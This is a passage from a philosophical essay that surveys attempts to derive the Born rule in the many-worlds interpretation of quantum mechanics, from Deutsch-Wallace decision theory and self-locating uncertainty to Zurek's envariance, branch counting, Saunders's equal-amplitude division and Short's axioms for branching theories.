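March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, explains why real people are unlikely to end up like Everley. Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault had argued in 2014 that the theorem either conflicts with observed frequencies or is unnecessary, since people in ordinary branches can learn the Born rule from experience. March answers that the theorem concerns conditional credences, which are what Alice should expect on the supposition that the many-worlds interpretation is true and that her atom is in a certain state. If she then sees something very different, she can give up the supposition.

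Everley's record has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶¹, so if she gave even a one-in-a-trillion credence to a rival theory on which "plus" had a probability of 0.9, she would quickly become almost certain of that theory. She still believes in many worlds only because Jansson stipulates that she is completely certain of it. This argument answers Dawid and Thébault, and on March's reading the theorem isn't redundant, because it is what makes the Born rule a prediction of the many-worlds interpretation. But the argument doesn't answer Jansson, who can ask why the conditional credences should match the weights.

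### Would the axioms work in a single world?

If the axioms express general norms, they should also be useful to people who believe in only one world. Wallace denies that such people can use his proof. If Alice's two amplitudes are equal, the symmetry between the results is supposed to show that she should treat them alike. In a single world only one result occurs, so something must break the symmetry. Wallace argues that one must then make probabilistic assumptions about whatever breaks it, and that this defeats the purpose of the proof.

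Steeger (2022), in *One world is (probably) just as good as many*, tests this claim on the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm. In that theory the wave function branches as it does in Everett's, but it also guides particles that have definite positions. The particles end up in just one branch, so a measurement has one result. Their exact starting positions determine which result occurs and break the symmetry.

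Steeger replies that nobody can know the exact positions in advance. People get reliable knowledge of quantum systems only through decoherence, and it tells them nothing beyond the wave function. If chance is whatever should guide the credences of people with the information they can get, then chances in the pilot-wave theory depend only on the wave function. Suppose that Alice turns her device upside down, which swaps the amplitudes of the two readings. If the amplitudes are equal, the final wave function is the same as before, so "up" and "down" must have the same chance. The rest of the proof, including the division into equal parts, then goes through. (Steeger simply assumes that chances obey the axioms of probability, which Wallace's full proof derives from preferences, so only part of the derivation carries over.)

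March, in *Many worlds or one*, objects that the Principal Principle allows evidence that people can't obtain. For Lewis, every detail of the past is admissible, however hard it is to discover. If someone knew exactly how a deterministic coin had left her hand, her credence in heads should be 0 or 1, and it doesn't matter that nobody ever knows this. The pilot-wave theory also uses the particles' starting positions to explain why one result occurred and not another. If Alice somehow knew these positions, it would be rational for her to bet accordingly.

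In many worlds, by contrast, there is nothing further to know. Before the measurement, all the Alices who will later see different results are physically identical, including their brains. March concludes that none of them can follow a strategy that depends on which branch will be hers, so their preferences can depend only on the quantum state. On this view, Steeger has derived "epistemic chances", the philosopher Wayne Myrvold's term for values that all reasonable initial credences approach once the dynamics has had time to act on them.

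March seems right to me about chance in Lewis's sense. But even if Steeger is wrong about that, the exchange supports the generality of state supervenience. Both sides can accept that preferences should depend only on what an act brings about, or on what one can know about it. They disagree about what else there is for preferences to depend on, which is a question about the world. The norm also makes sense for a Newtonian die, although someone who knew everything about the die would know how it will land and have no other outcomes to consider. Still, the pilot-wave theory also has amplitudes, so Steeger's proof doesn't show that the other axioms, such as continuity, don't depend on them.

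### Agents who break the rules and prosper

Adlam and Barandes object to the whole strategy. Like Bob, anyone told to follow these axioms can ask why, and an Everettian can't yet answer that following them makes success more likely. Whatever rules the Everettian recommends, some branches also contain people who were just like you until now, but who constantly break the rules and do very well. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after the character in the television series *Seinfeld* who prospers by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him. They argue that you can't rule out being one yourself.

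The best Everettian reply is that violating the axioms is a defect in a person's preferences, whether or not that person succeeds. Suppose that Alice prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Whichever drink she chooses, she would rather have had another. Her preferences are defective now, even if she later becomes rich. So finding people who have circular preferences and good luck doesn't count against the ordering axiom.

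Also, Alice makes each decision for all her successors. If she pays too much for "up" tickets, some of them get rich and others go broke, and it would be odd for her to consider only the rich ones. Adlam and Barandes would say that we ignore lucky gamblers in ordinary life because they are improbable, and that an Everettian isn't yet entitled to ignore them on that ground. But this reply doesn't require Alice to ignore anyone. She only has to count the unlucky successors too, and the axioms then determine how much each successor counts.

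The possibility that you are a Costanza agent also helps the sceptic less than it seems to. If March is right that people who will end up in different branches are physically identical beforehand, then nobody can decide to break the rules *because* she is one of the lucky ones. The possibility therefore gives her no usable reason to break them, although this doesn't show that being a Costanza agent is improbable.

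The remaining objection is that the axioms themselves need justification. For ordering and diachronic consistency, this objection would also count against decision theory in a single world. It is more serious for an axiom that people in a single world have never needed.

### Losses that fail to arrive

Everettians might try to give a reason to follow the Born rule that does not depend on probability, by using a "Dutch book", a set of bets like the one in Ramsey and de Finetti's argument. If someone who ignores the Born rule would lose money on these bets in *every* branch, we can criticize her without saying which branches are likely.

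Bob's rescaled fourth powers show how this might work. He values a dollar ticket on "up" at 80 cents and one on "down" at 20 cents. These prices add up to a dollar, so a bookmaker can't exploit them immediately. But suppose that Bob buys the "up" ticket for 80 cents, and that after the measurement, before he looks at the result, a photon divides the "up" branch into two equal parts. As before, this lowers his credence in "up" to 2/3, so he will sell the ticket back for about 67 cents. He has lost 13 cents in every branch. (He could protect himself by working out his prices from the final set of branches, but then he would have to foresee every later division.)

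Adlam and Barandes reply that the loss is never certain. Quantum mechanics allows extremely unlikely events of almost every kind, and in a many-worlds universe they all occur in some branch. In some "super-maverick" branches, the bookmaker's brain spontaneously changes state and he doesn't go through with the bets. Bob therefore avoids the loss in some branches, and the Everettian can't dismiss these exceptions as improbable without circular reasoning.

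One could say that branches with such tiny amplitudes aren't really there. Adlam and Barandes quote Wallace's phrase "trick of the light" for patterns too faint to count as real structures. They answer that all the super-maverick branches would have to fall below some amplitude threshold, and that nothing in the theory sets one. They also deny that ignoring these branches is an ordinary approximation. When an astronomer treats a slightly flattened planet as a sphere, Newtonian mechanics determines how much this affects what she will observe. In many worlds, we can't work out how much ignoring a low-amplitude branch affects what we should expect to observe until we know how amplitudes relate to expectation.

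This is a good objection to using Dutch books as independent support for the Born rule. It is weaker against Wallace's proof, which starts from axioms about preferences and doesn't depend on anyone losing money with certainty. An Everettian can treat the bookmaker's lapse as one more outcome. The "up" ticket then leads to several kinds of branches, including some strange ones, and the theorem gives each a value in proportion to its weight.

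But the proof also compares states that are supposed to be exactly equal, and stray components could make them slightly different, so Wallace needs continuity. His axiom requires only that a clear preference survive changes of sufficiently small amplitude, not that branches stop existing below some threshold. It doesn't assume the Born rule, because the rule of fourth powers also gives a branch less importance as its amplitude approaches zero. But it does assume that amplitude matters to choice, so if nothing more general supported it, continuity would be a weak version of the amplitude principle.

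Wallace could support continuity by appealing to what people can do. In a passage Jansson quotes, he compares unworkable strategies to telling a trader to "always buy shares that are going to increase in value". If Mandolesi is right about the tails of wave functions, every act gives every possible outcome at least a tiny amplitude. Someone who cared about all these outcomes equally, whatever their amplitudes, would have no reason to choose one act over another, because all her acts would have the same outcomes. The norm that preferences should be able to guide actions applies in any world with agents, and it gives an Everettian a practical reason to let very small amplitudes count for very little. It doesn't show that the people in low-amplitude branches matter less, or that Alice should be confident that she won't turn out to be one of them.

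## Can general principles about self-location and symmetry yield it?

Wallace's proof concerns what Alice should choose before her measurement. Other derivations concern what she should believe just after it, when the universe has branched but she has not yet looked at the device. There are then two Alices, and each can wonder which branch she is in, even if she knows the whole wave function. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. It offers an answer to the incoherence problem, since there is now a fact that each Alice doesn't know and can assign a credence to. To get the Born rule, an Everettian still needs a principle that determines how confident each Alice should be that she is in the "up" branch.

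### Uncertainty after the measurement

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2015) argue that real observers always go through such a period. In a realistic apparatus at room temperature, decoherence takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, but a brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought. Alice may have no time to deliberate, but she can work out later what her credences should have been.

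One can question whether there really are two Alices during this period. Her body hasn't yet reacted to the reading, so one can write the state in two ways:

(Alice) × [√(2/3) (device reads "up") + √(1/3) (device reads "down")]

√(2/3) (Alice, device reads "up") + √(1/3) (Alice, device reads "down")

These are mathematically equal, but the first suggests one Alice and a device that has branched, while the second suggests two Alices. Sebens and Carroll adopt the second picture, in which the whole universe branches whenever any part of it does. People on Earth then branch constantly, without noticing, because of events in the Andromeda galaxy. They prefer this picture because in the first, whether something has branched depends on how we choose to divide the world into systems.

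That is a good reason to describe the situation this way, but it may not show that there are two people with something to be uncertain about. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, questions whether observers can meaningfully be uncertain of their location in the universal wave function. Kent thinks the problems are probably fatal to the approach but does not claim to prove it. Lewis (2009), in *Probability, Self-Location, and Quantum Branching*, argues that any probabilities in many worlds would have to measure this kind of uncertainty, and that branching lacks the structure those probabilities need.

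Sebens and Carroll accept that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. They suggest that she should nevertheless bet as all her successors will wish she had. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the reading is "up". If each successor has a credence of 2/3 in "up" before she looks, each will be glad to own the ticket. Sebens and Carroll admit that this requires each successor to care only about what happens in her own branch.

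### The Epistemic Separability Principle

Adam Elga invented a case of self-locating uncertainty that involves no quantum mechanics. Dr. Evil, who lives in a base on the moon, learns that philosophers on Earth have built a perfect replica of the base, containing a duplicate of him whose experiences are exactly like his. Elga asks how confident Dr. Evil should be that he is on the moon.

Sebens and Carroll argue that the answer, whatever it is, shouldn't depend on what is happening deep inside the Earth or on Neptune, unless those events affect one of the bases or someone on Neptune builds another duplicate. They generalize this into the Epistemic Separability Principle, under which, if several observers have identical experiences, a person's credence that she is a particular one of them should not depend on the state of the environment.

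The exact version concerns subsystems, parts of the universe that one can treat as physical systems in their own right. Take a set S of subsystems that together contain everyone whose experiences match Alice's. Her credence that she is in a particular subsystem X should be the same in every universe that contains the same subsystems in the same states and has no further copies of her elsewhere. Sebens and Carroll write this as

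P(X | U) = P(X | S),

where U is the whole universe.

This principle does not mention amplitudes, and Dr. Evil could follow it in a Newtonian world. It also passes the stricter test for basic principles, because anyone who understands Dr. Evil's question can see why the weather on Neptune is irrelevant to it. If the Born rule follows from this principle and the facts about Alice's wave function, the derivation meets the generality requirement.

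The quantum version is narrower. When Alice has made a measurement but not yet seen the result, her credence in each reading should depend only on the *reduced density matrix* of herself and her device. This is the standard mathematical description of one part of a larger quantum system, and one obtains it by summing over the states of everything else. In Alice's case, it amounts to a list with two entries:

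- (Alice, device reads "up"), with weight 2/3
- (Alice, device reads "down"), with weight 1/3

A physical operation on the environment alone leaves this list unchanged.

To get from the general principle to the quantum one, Sebens and Carroll have to make several claims about what exists in a quantum world. One is that the reduced density matrix is the state of Alice and her device. Textbooks often justify this by showing that the matrix gives the right probabilities for measurements, which would be circular in a derivation of those probabilities. They instead require that the states of the subsystems, together with facts about how the subsystems are connected, determine the state of the whole. They also require that a subsystem's state determine how it evolves when nothing disturbs it. Reduced density matrices meet both conditions, although Sebens and Carroll don't show that nothing else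 would.

They also treat each entry in the list as a subsystem and count its weight as part of its state because, as they explain in a footnote, nobody could reconstruct the state of the whole list without the weights. Finally, one entry may correspond to several branches of the universe. If a distant photon goes both left and right in the "up" branch, there are three Alices, but the list still has two entries.

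The derivation therefore uses amplitudes as part of a description of the world, like the fact about the liver in the paracetamol example. It contains no norm that directly requires Alice to care about amplitudes.

### The derivation for equal amplitudes

Suppose that "up" and "down" each have a weight of 1/2, and that the device has a second display. In one wiring, the second display shows a heart if the reading is "up" and a diamond if it is "down". The state before Alice looks is then

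A: √(1/2) (Alice, "up", heart) + √(1/2) (Alice, "down", diamond).

With the wires to the second display reversed, it would have been

B: √(1/2) (Alice, "up", diamond) + √(1/2) (Alice, "down", heart).

The derivation has four steps:

1. Consider only Alice and the first display. Their reduced density matrix is the same in A and B, so her credence in "down" should be the same in both.
2. Consider only Alice and the second display. Their reduced density matrix is also the same in A and B, so her credence in the heart should be the same in both.
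3. In A, the branch with the heart is the "up" branch, so her credences in the heart and in "up" should be equal. In B, the branch with the heart is the "down" branch, so her credences in the heart and in "down" should be equal.
4. Putting these together, her credence in "up" in A equals her credence in the heart in A, which equals her credence in the heart in B, which equals her credence in "down" in B, which equals her credence in "down" in A. Since "up" and "down" are the only possibilities, each gets 1/2.

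The argument assumes that the "up" and "down" branches have equal weight, but not that they are alike in any other way. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the second step fails, because swapping the wires changes the weight of the heart from 2/3 to 1/3. In this case, Sebens and Carroll divide the larger branch into equal parts, much as Deutsch and Wallace do, and reach a credence of 2/3 in "up".

This also shows that the principle is consistent only if weight counts as part of a branch's state. If it didn't, the second step would work for unequal weights too, and Alice's credence in "up" would have to be 1/2, but dividing the larger branch would still give 2/3.

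The equal and unequal cases also differ in the number of Alices. Reversing the wires in the equal case leaves two, so even someone who gives every copy of Alice equal credence can accept that derivation. Dividing the "up" branch in the unequal case creates a third. The general principle makes an exception for changes that create copies elsewhere, so one might expect the same exception here.

Sebens and Carroll explain why the exception is necessary for Dr. Evil. If a new duplicate on Neptune couldn't change the credences in the two original locations, those credences would still add up to 1, leaving none for Neptune. Alice doesn't have this problem, because the two "up" Alices can share a credence of 2/3. Sebens and Carroll admit that this does not fully vindicate the quantum principle, and they call their derivation provisional.

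That seems right. The general principle doesn't rule out the view that a third Alice is as relevant as a third Dr. Evil. The quantum principle excludes this view by treating everything outside Alice and her device as mere environment, even when changes there produce more Alices. This is the most doubtful step, and it has nothing to do with whether the principle is general enough.

### Two related arguments

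The physicist Wojciech Zurek had used similar mathematics in 2005. As Sebens and Carroll present the argument, Zurek begins with an atom whose two results have equal amplitudes and are correlated with two states of the environment, E₁ and E₂:

√(1/2) (atom up, E₁) + √(1/2) (atom down, E₂).

"Up" and E₁ always occur together, so they must be equally probable. If an operation on the environment exchanges E₁ and E₂, "down" then occurs with E₁, so those two must be equally probable after the exchange. Zurek assumes that the exchange changes neither the atom's own state nor the environment's, and that the probabilities for each depend only on its own state. "Up" and "down" must therefore have been equally probable before the exchange too. Zurek calls the symmetry behind this argument *envariance*, short for environment-assisted invariance.

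Zurek's two assumptions together closely resemble the quantum version of the separability principle. Sebens and Carroll object mainly that Zurek leaves the incoherence problem unsolved, whereas they can interpret the probabilities as an observer's credences about which branch she is in.

*In Defence of the Self-Location Uncertainty Account of Probability* (McQueen and Vaidman, 2019) also uses self-locating uncertainty, but starts from a symmetry principle and a locality principle. In their setup, as described in *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023), the wave function of a single particle consists of N equal and widely separated packets, each at a different space station with one agent on board. Every agent takes a sleeping pill. If the detector at her station finds the particle, someone moves her to another room that looks identical inside.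 The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes up, that she has been moved.

McQueen and Vaidman hold that agents should assign equal probabilities in symmetric situations. In a symmetric case with N stations, exactly one station finds the particle in each branch, so each agent's credence should be 1/N. Their locality principle implies that changes to distant packets don't affect what an agent should believe about her own station. If her packet has weight 1/N, her credence should therefore be 1/N even when the rest of the wave function is spread unevenly among the other stations.

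Neither principle mentions amplitudes. However, *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that results with equal amplitudes usually don't correspond to places that one could exchange, so the argument is not a general proof. Vaidman (2020), in *Derivations of the Born Rule*, has similar doubts about symmetry arguments. The possible results in realistic cases differ in many respects, so we would have to prove that only their amplitudes matter, which Vaidman doubts anyone can do without further assumptions. He illustrates this with an "Equal rule" that gives the same probability to every result with a nonzero amplitude. This rule is consistent with the deterministic law of quantum mechanics, although experiments contradict it.

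### Pure and superficial uncertainty

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam rejects this whole approach. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's location. Suppose you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is. In each possible world you woke up at only one time, so you are wondering which possible world is actual. Adlam calls this *superficially* self-locating uncertainty. A physical process determined when you woke up, and your credences should reflect what you know about that process. Someone else could have the same credences about you.

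Dr. Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating. He and his duplicate live in the same possible world, and he may know every physical fact about it without knowing which of the two he is. An outsider can't usefully ask this question about him, because picking out one of the two men, perhaps as the one on the moon, already answers it. Alice's uncertainty after her measurement is also purely self-locating, because all the branches belong to one possible world.

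Adlam claims that only the rules of probability constrain purely self-locating credences. She first considers whether practical success could constrain them too, using an example adapted from the philosopher David Albert. While you sleep, scientists make five copies of you and destroy your original body. They randomly assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the copies and feed each copy in proportion to its number for a year, so the copies end up with very different masses. When the copies wake up, each must bet on its own number before it can tell how heavy it is. Their experiences are identical, so they will all approach the bet in the same way.

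If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five will win. But they might care more about winnings that go to heavier copies. If they do, and their masses are proportional to their numbers, they should all bet on 10, because the copy with that number has 10/18 of the total mass. In the first case they act as if each had a credence of 1/5 that she is the heaviest copy, and in the second as if that credence were 10/18. Adlam concludes that these credences only express how much one cares about each copy, as Greaves's caring measure does.

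The example shows that bets alone don't determine what the copies should believe. The copies may still have reason to favor one set of beliefs, since a copy could bet on 10 out of concern for the heaviest copy while thinking that she is probably one of the others. Mass also differs from branch weight. Sebens and Carroll can divide a high-weight branch into equal parts by acting only on Alice's environment, but nobody can divide a heavy person into several lighter people that way, so their argument for weighting by squared moduli has no counterpart for mass.

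### Symmetry without selection

Adlam then asks whether a principle of rational belief could do what practical success cannot. An obvious candidate is to treat possibilities equally when we have no reason to favor any. This runs into Bertrand's paradox, in which different ways of dividing up the possibilities lead to different probabilities, as they do for the needle and the floorboards. Likewise, one could divide the five copies into portions of equal mass rather than by person.

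As with needles and dice, we can tell which division to use from the process that produces the outcome. In Adlam and Barandes's marble jar example, 43% would be the wrong credence in red if the person picking preferred red marbles.

Adlam and Barandes also give the example of a dartboard. A round board looks the same however one rotates it, but this doesn't justify giving each quarter a probability of 1/4, because the player may tend to hit the upper left. The relevant symmetry is that of the throws. They add that if we favor equal probabilities when we know nothing about the player, this is only because we know roughly how people throw darts.

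Adlam and Barandes argue that many worlds is like a dartboard at which nobody throws a dart. A physical process with symmetries produces both branches, but no further process places Alice in one branch instead of the other. The symmetries used in Zurek's derivation and in Sebens and Carroll's therefore can't be symmetries of a selection process. Adlam and Barandes conclude that these derivations are no better motivated than a primitive principle that one ought to obey the Born rule.

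This conclusion is too strong. Unlike a primitive principle, the separability principle gives Alice a reason to prefer squares to fourth powers, because under the fourth-power rule a distant photon can change her credence in "up". One can question that reason, but it is more than a restatement of the Born rule.

The examples also involve a different kind of ignorance from Alice's. The symmetry of a dartboard is a poor guide because a player's habits, which we may not know, may break it. Alice's case involves no such process. Adlam thinks this makes her situation worse, since no fact could then favor one credence over another. But it is not obvious that symmetries stop mattering when nothing could break them.

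If Adlam is right, Dr. Evil could be 99% confident that he is on the moon whenever there is a storm on Neptune, and 1% confident whenever there isn't. As long as his credences obey the rules of probability, he makes no mistake. That is hard to believe, even though no process placed him in either base. Adlam could reply that our intuitions come from superficial cases, such as wondering what time it is, and are unreliable here. The warning is fair, but it gives no positive reason to think that Dr. Evil's credences are acceptable.

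Adlam discusses a related objection that Kelvin McQueen suggested to her. If you know that none of the observers whose experiences match yours is a computer simulation, you can be certain that you are not one. The objection is that if exactly one of 1,000 such observers is a simulation, you should be almost certain that you are not that one. Adlam replies that the two cases are less alike than they seem. In the first, you can be certain because your experiences are incompatible with being a simulation, and this is no longer true in the second, however many other observers there are. Her reply explains the certainty in the first case, but it still allows you to be 99% confident that you are the only simulation among 1,000 observers, which many people will find implausible.

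### Indifference between similar observers

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends Center Indifference, the principle that if two locations in the same possible world are both compatible with your evidence, you should be equally confident of each. He generalizes from a case in which two people who are exact duplicates are in indistinguishable rooms, and both know this. A credence of 0.281 that one is in the first room would be consistent, but Builes thinks 1/2 is the only answer that isn't arbitrary.

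Builes argues that the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another, such as simplicity, don't apply here. Even if one room is simpler, somebody has to be in each, so it can't be simpler overall for you to be in that one. He also points out that any other rule leads to a strange disagreement. Suppose the person in the second room will soon be tortured, and you are fairly confident that you are in the first. Your duplicate has the same evidence and is equally confident that he is in the first room, so each of you thinks the other will probably be tortured.

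Adlam answers that the disagreement is a problem only if there is a single rational way to assign these credences, and she denies that there is. She also distinguishes having reasons that happen to balance from being in a situation where there couldn't be any reasons. Our reasons about a fair die favor each side equally, but we have no reasons about the two rooms, and she sees no need to respond in the same way. Her comparison with the Die Principle questions his division of the possibilities by observer. This argument seems weaker, because the question "Which of these people am I?" already has one possible answer for each person, though it doesn't follow that those answers deserve equal credence.

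Builes considers the view that someone without reasons should have an imprecise credence in being in the first room, one that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. He objects that, on the standard understanding of such credences, this person would not be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they are in the first room.

Indifference also causes problems. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) discusses Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, exist for a moment and have random experiences. Some cosmological theories imply that most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. If you are indifferent between all observers with that evidence, you must either reject the theory, however good the evidence for it, or believe that you are probably hallucinating.

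One could avoid this by giving less credence to being a deceived observer, but Dogramaci and colleagues show that this has odd results too. Suppose that one person, whose perceptions are accurate, lives on Monday and then dies. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a deceived person lives on Tuesday, and if it lands tails, an undeceived person does. Suppose also that in any one world, being a particular deceived person gets a tenth of the credence of being a particular undeceived one. Anyone who knows that it is Monday should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, since the toss is still to come. The four possibilities therefore get credences in these proportions:

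| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 |

The total is 3.1, so before you have any evidence, your credence in heads should be 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35, although the coin is fair.

The more immediate difficulty for an Everettian is that Center Indifference seems to conflict with the Born rule. If there are just two Alices, Builes's rule gives each a credence of 1/2 that she is in the "up" branch, while Sebens and Carroll's gives 2/3. Builes replies that fewer than 20% of philosophers accept or lean toward the many-worlds interpretation, and that how his principle applies to that interpretation is disputed. He cites Sebens and Carroll's claim that the reasoning behind indifference, properly applied, leads to the Born rule.

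They defend this claim with a stronger version of their principle, under which the subsystems' locations in space and time also don't matter. Exchanging Dr. Evil's base with its physically identical replica would leave the universe exactly as it was, so he should be equally confident of being in either. The argument doesn't apply to the two Alices if their branches have different weights, because exchanging the weights would change the state.

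The stronger principle also covers cases in which, according to Sebens and Carroll, the simple amplitude principle gives the wrong answer. Suppose "up" and "down" each have a weight of 1/2. After "down", researchers wake a sleeping woman once. After "up", they wake her on two successive days and erase her memory of the first awakening before the second. Each of the three awakenings is in a branch with a weight of 1/2, so when she wakes she should give each a credence of 1/3, and her credence in "up" should be 2/3. Her credence depends on both the branch weights and the number of awakenings in each branch.

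Center Indifference and the separability principle both make sense in worlds without amplitudes, so they meet the generality requirement. They give the same result for Dr. Evil but different results for Alice, so their generality is no reason to prefer either one. To get 2/3, an Everettian has to show that a difference in weight is a good reason to treat the two Alices differently, and that a change in the environment should not change Alice's credences even when it creates another Alice.

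## Which rules for weighting branches carry over from one theory to another?

Someone who accepts the generality requirement can look for a better rule than the amplitude principle, one that makes sense in many kinds of branching universe and gives Alice 2/3 once we add the facts about quantum mechanics. The simplest candidate is branch counting, which gives every branch equal credence. It makes sense wherever there are branches, but if Alice's measurement produces one "up" branch and one "down" branch, it gives her 1/2 for each.

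### Counting branches

One objection to branch counting is that the count can change while Alice learns nothing. Suppose her device measures a second atom only if the first reading is "up", and she hasn't looked at any results. Before the second measurement there are two branches, so under branch counting her credence that the first reading was "up" should be 1/2. Afterwards there are three, two of which have "up" as the first reading, so her credence should be 2/3.

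Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, answers that people should count branches only when they observe the result. If Alice looks before the second measurement, her credence in "up" should be 1/2. If she keeps her eyes closed until after it, her credence should be 2/3. The revised rule gives one answer for each observation. But what she should believe about the first atom still depends on when she opens her eyes, and that is much of the reason the original rule looked wrong. Khawaja grants that this seems odd, but replies that credences about one's own location may depend on things like when one looks, even though chances do not.

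Khawaja offers two arguments for the rule. One is that it minimizes the total inaccuracy of Alice's successors, if we add up their inaccuracies without weighting them. The choice of weighting determines the result, as it did in the dispute between Bob and the defender of the amplitude principle, so Khawaja needs a reason to count the successors equally. His reason is that amplitudes make no difference to what life is like inside a branch. Pain is just as bad in a low-weight branch, and he finds it extreme to claim that we should accept agony for millions of low-weight successors to benefit a handful with high weight. That is a strong reason to care about all of one's successors, but it is less clear that it helps Alice work out which of them she is.

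The other argument uses exchangeability, the condition that two arrangements of the same events should be equally credible if they differ only in order. With three branches and three observers, there are six ways to place the observers. The same number of observers see "up" in all six, so Alice should give each a credence of 1/6. She is in any particular branch in two of the six, so her credence in each branch should be 1/3. Khawaja considers this condition much weaker than a general principle of indifference, but it has the same effect here because it treats all the placements as equal. People normally accept exchangeability only for events they consider alike. Someone who thinks a test becomes less reliable during the day will think an error more likely to have come in the evening than in the morning. An Everettian who thinks weight matters can similarly deny that the placements are alike.

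The more common objection, from Wallace, is that there is no definite number of branches to count. In a passage that Khawaja quotes, Wallace adds that although interference limits how finely branches can be divided, that limit is itself vague.

Khawaja replies that vagueness doesn't usually make a norm useless. The chances in statistical mechanics may be vague, because they depend on the universe having started in a state of "low" entropy, but people still use them to guide belief. If reasonable ways of counting put between 40% and 60% of the branches in the "up" group, Alice could adopt an imprecise credence covering that range. The range would still be unrelated to her amplitudes, since the count depends on how many distinguishable ways the device can register each reading.

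This works only if the range is fairly narrow. If we can draw the boundaries so that nearly all the branches are "up", or so that nearly all are "down", Alice's credence will span almost the whole range from 0 to 1 and the rule will give her almost no guidance. Khawaja does not show that reasonable ways of counting agree more closely than that. He also isn't trying to rescue the many-worlds interpretation. Laboratory frequencies match the Born rule, so if counting were the right rule for a branching universe, those frequencies would be evidence that we don't live in one.

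### Counting equal parts

In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, Saunders (2024) tries to reconcile branch counting with the Born rule. He agrees that there is no natural smallest branch, but argues that ratios of branch numbers can still make sense if we divide the wave function in the right way. He takes the idea from nineteenth-century physics. Boltzmann divided the possible states of a gas into cells of equal size and counted them. Gibbs imagined a large collection of gases spread unevenly over the possible states, which suggests choosing cells that each contain an equal share of the collection.

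The quantum version of Boltzmann's method is to divide the possible configurations into cells of equal size and count each cell in which the wave function isn't zero. This leads to contradictions. Suppose there are three cells, one for "up" and two for "down", each containing part of the wave function. The ratio for "up" is 1/3. If we redraw the boundary between the two "down" cells, keeping them equal in size, so that one contains all of the "down" part of the wave function, the other is empty and no longer counts. The ratio for "up" becomes 1/2, although nothing physical has changed.

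The quantum version of Gibbs's method is to divide the wave function into parts of equal amplitude. If Alice's wave function has three such parts, two are "up" and one is "down". With ten parts, six can be "up" and three "down", and the last contains some of each, so the ratio for "up" is between 0.6 and 0.7. With a hundred parts, it is between 0.66 and 0.67. Saunders proves that the Born rule's value always lies within such an interval, however one divides the wave function into equal parts, so no two divisions contradict each other.

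This method does not assume that squares are special. Parts with equal amplitudes have equal squares and equal fourth powers, so people who disagree about the power k can agree that the parts have equal weight. As in Deutsch's proof, the squares come from how amplitudes shrink when a state divides.

Khawaja objects that Saunders is no longer counting branches, because decoherence separates components when the interference between them is small enough, whether or not their amplitudes are equal. Saunders had argued that ordinary counting makes probability jump, because the proportion of "down" branches stays the same as the amplitude for "down" shrinks, then drops to zero when the amplitude reaches zero. Khawaja answers that this jump is not a problem for the physics. Whether a state has an exactly definite energy can also change abruptly under a tiny change of state, and nobody considers that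 property suspect.

Khawaja seems right that a jump is not enough to refute a rule. Saunders's argument that cells of equal size lead to contradictions is better because it doesn't rely on continuity. He also points out that even if decoherence fixed the smallest size of a cell, it would hardly fix its shape.

The reason Alice should match her credences to these ratios is less clear. Saunders says it is reasonable to give more weight to what is more frequent, and that before the measurement Alice has the same relations "in space, time and amplitude" to every part. Including amplitude in that list assumes that it is relevant. He also says that quantum probability is universal because quantum mechanics is, and that he is not proposing a theory of probability for every possible physical theory.

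### Three axioms for many kinds of branching universe

Short, in *Probability in many-worlds theories*, does look for a rule that covers several theories. He considers universes whose state is a list of possible worlds, each with a number that he calls its amplitude. The state changes linearly, so each new amplitude is a sum of fixed multiples of the old ones. He then asks what would be a natural way to pick one of these worlds at random, and proposes three axioms:

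1. The probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how it came about.
2. A world with zero amplitude has zero probability.
3. If a change acts separately on two groups of worlds, the total probability of each group stays the same. Probability cannot flow between worlds that the dynamics doesn't connect.

None of these axioms requires squaring amplitudes. The second uses amplitudes only to exclude worlds absent from the state.

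If worlds A and B have equal amplitudes and world C is empty, we can swap A and B by turning A into C, then B into A, and then C into B. At each step, one of the two worlds involved is empty, so by the second and third axioms all the probability moves with the amplitude. A and B have therefore exchanged probabilities. But their amplitudes were equal, so the state is the same as at the start, and by the first axiom the probabilities must be the same too. A and B are therefore equally probable.

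This partly answers Vaidman's worry that results with equal amplitudes may differ in other respects. Short derives the irrelevance of those differences from what happens when one world turns into another, rather than assuming it. Nobody could carry out such changes on whole worlds in practice, but quantum mechanics allows them in principle.

To get unequal probabilities, Short divides Alice's "up" world into two equal parts, as Deutsch and Wallace do, but without assumptions about bets or preferences. Under the third axiom, this division does not change the total probability of "up", so it must also have been 2/3 before the division.

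The same axioms give different rules in different universes:

| Theory | Amplitudes | How the state can change | Probability of a world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | Complex numbers whose squared moduli add up to 1 | The total of the squared moduli stays the same | The squared modulus |
| Unnormalized quantum | Complex numbers whose squared moduli have any finite total above zero | The total of the squared moduli stays the same | The squared modulus divided by the total |
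| Stochastic | Numbers that are never negative and add up to 1 | The total of the amplitudes stays the same | The amplitude itself |
| Discrete | Whole numbers of copies | Each copy turns into a finite number of copies | No rule satisfies the axioms |

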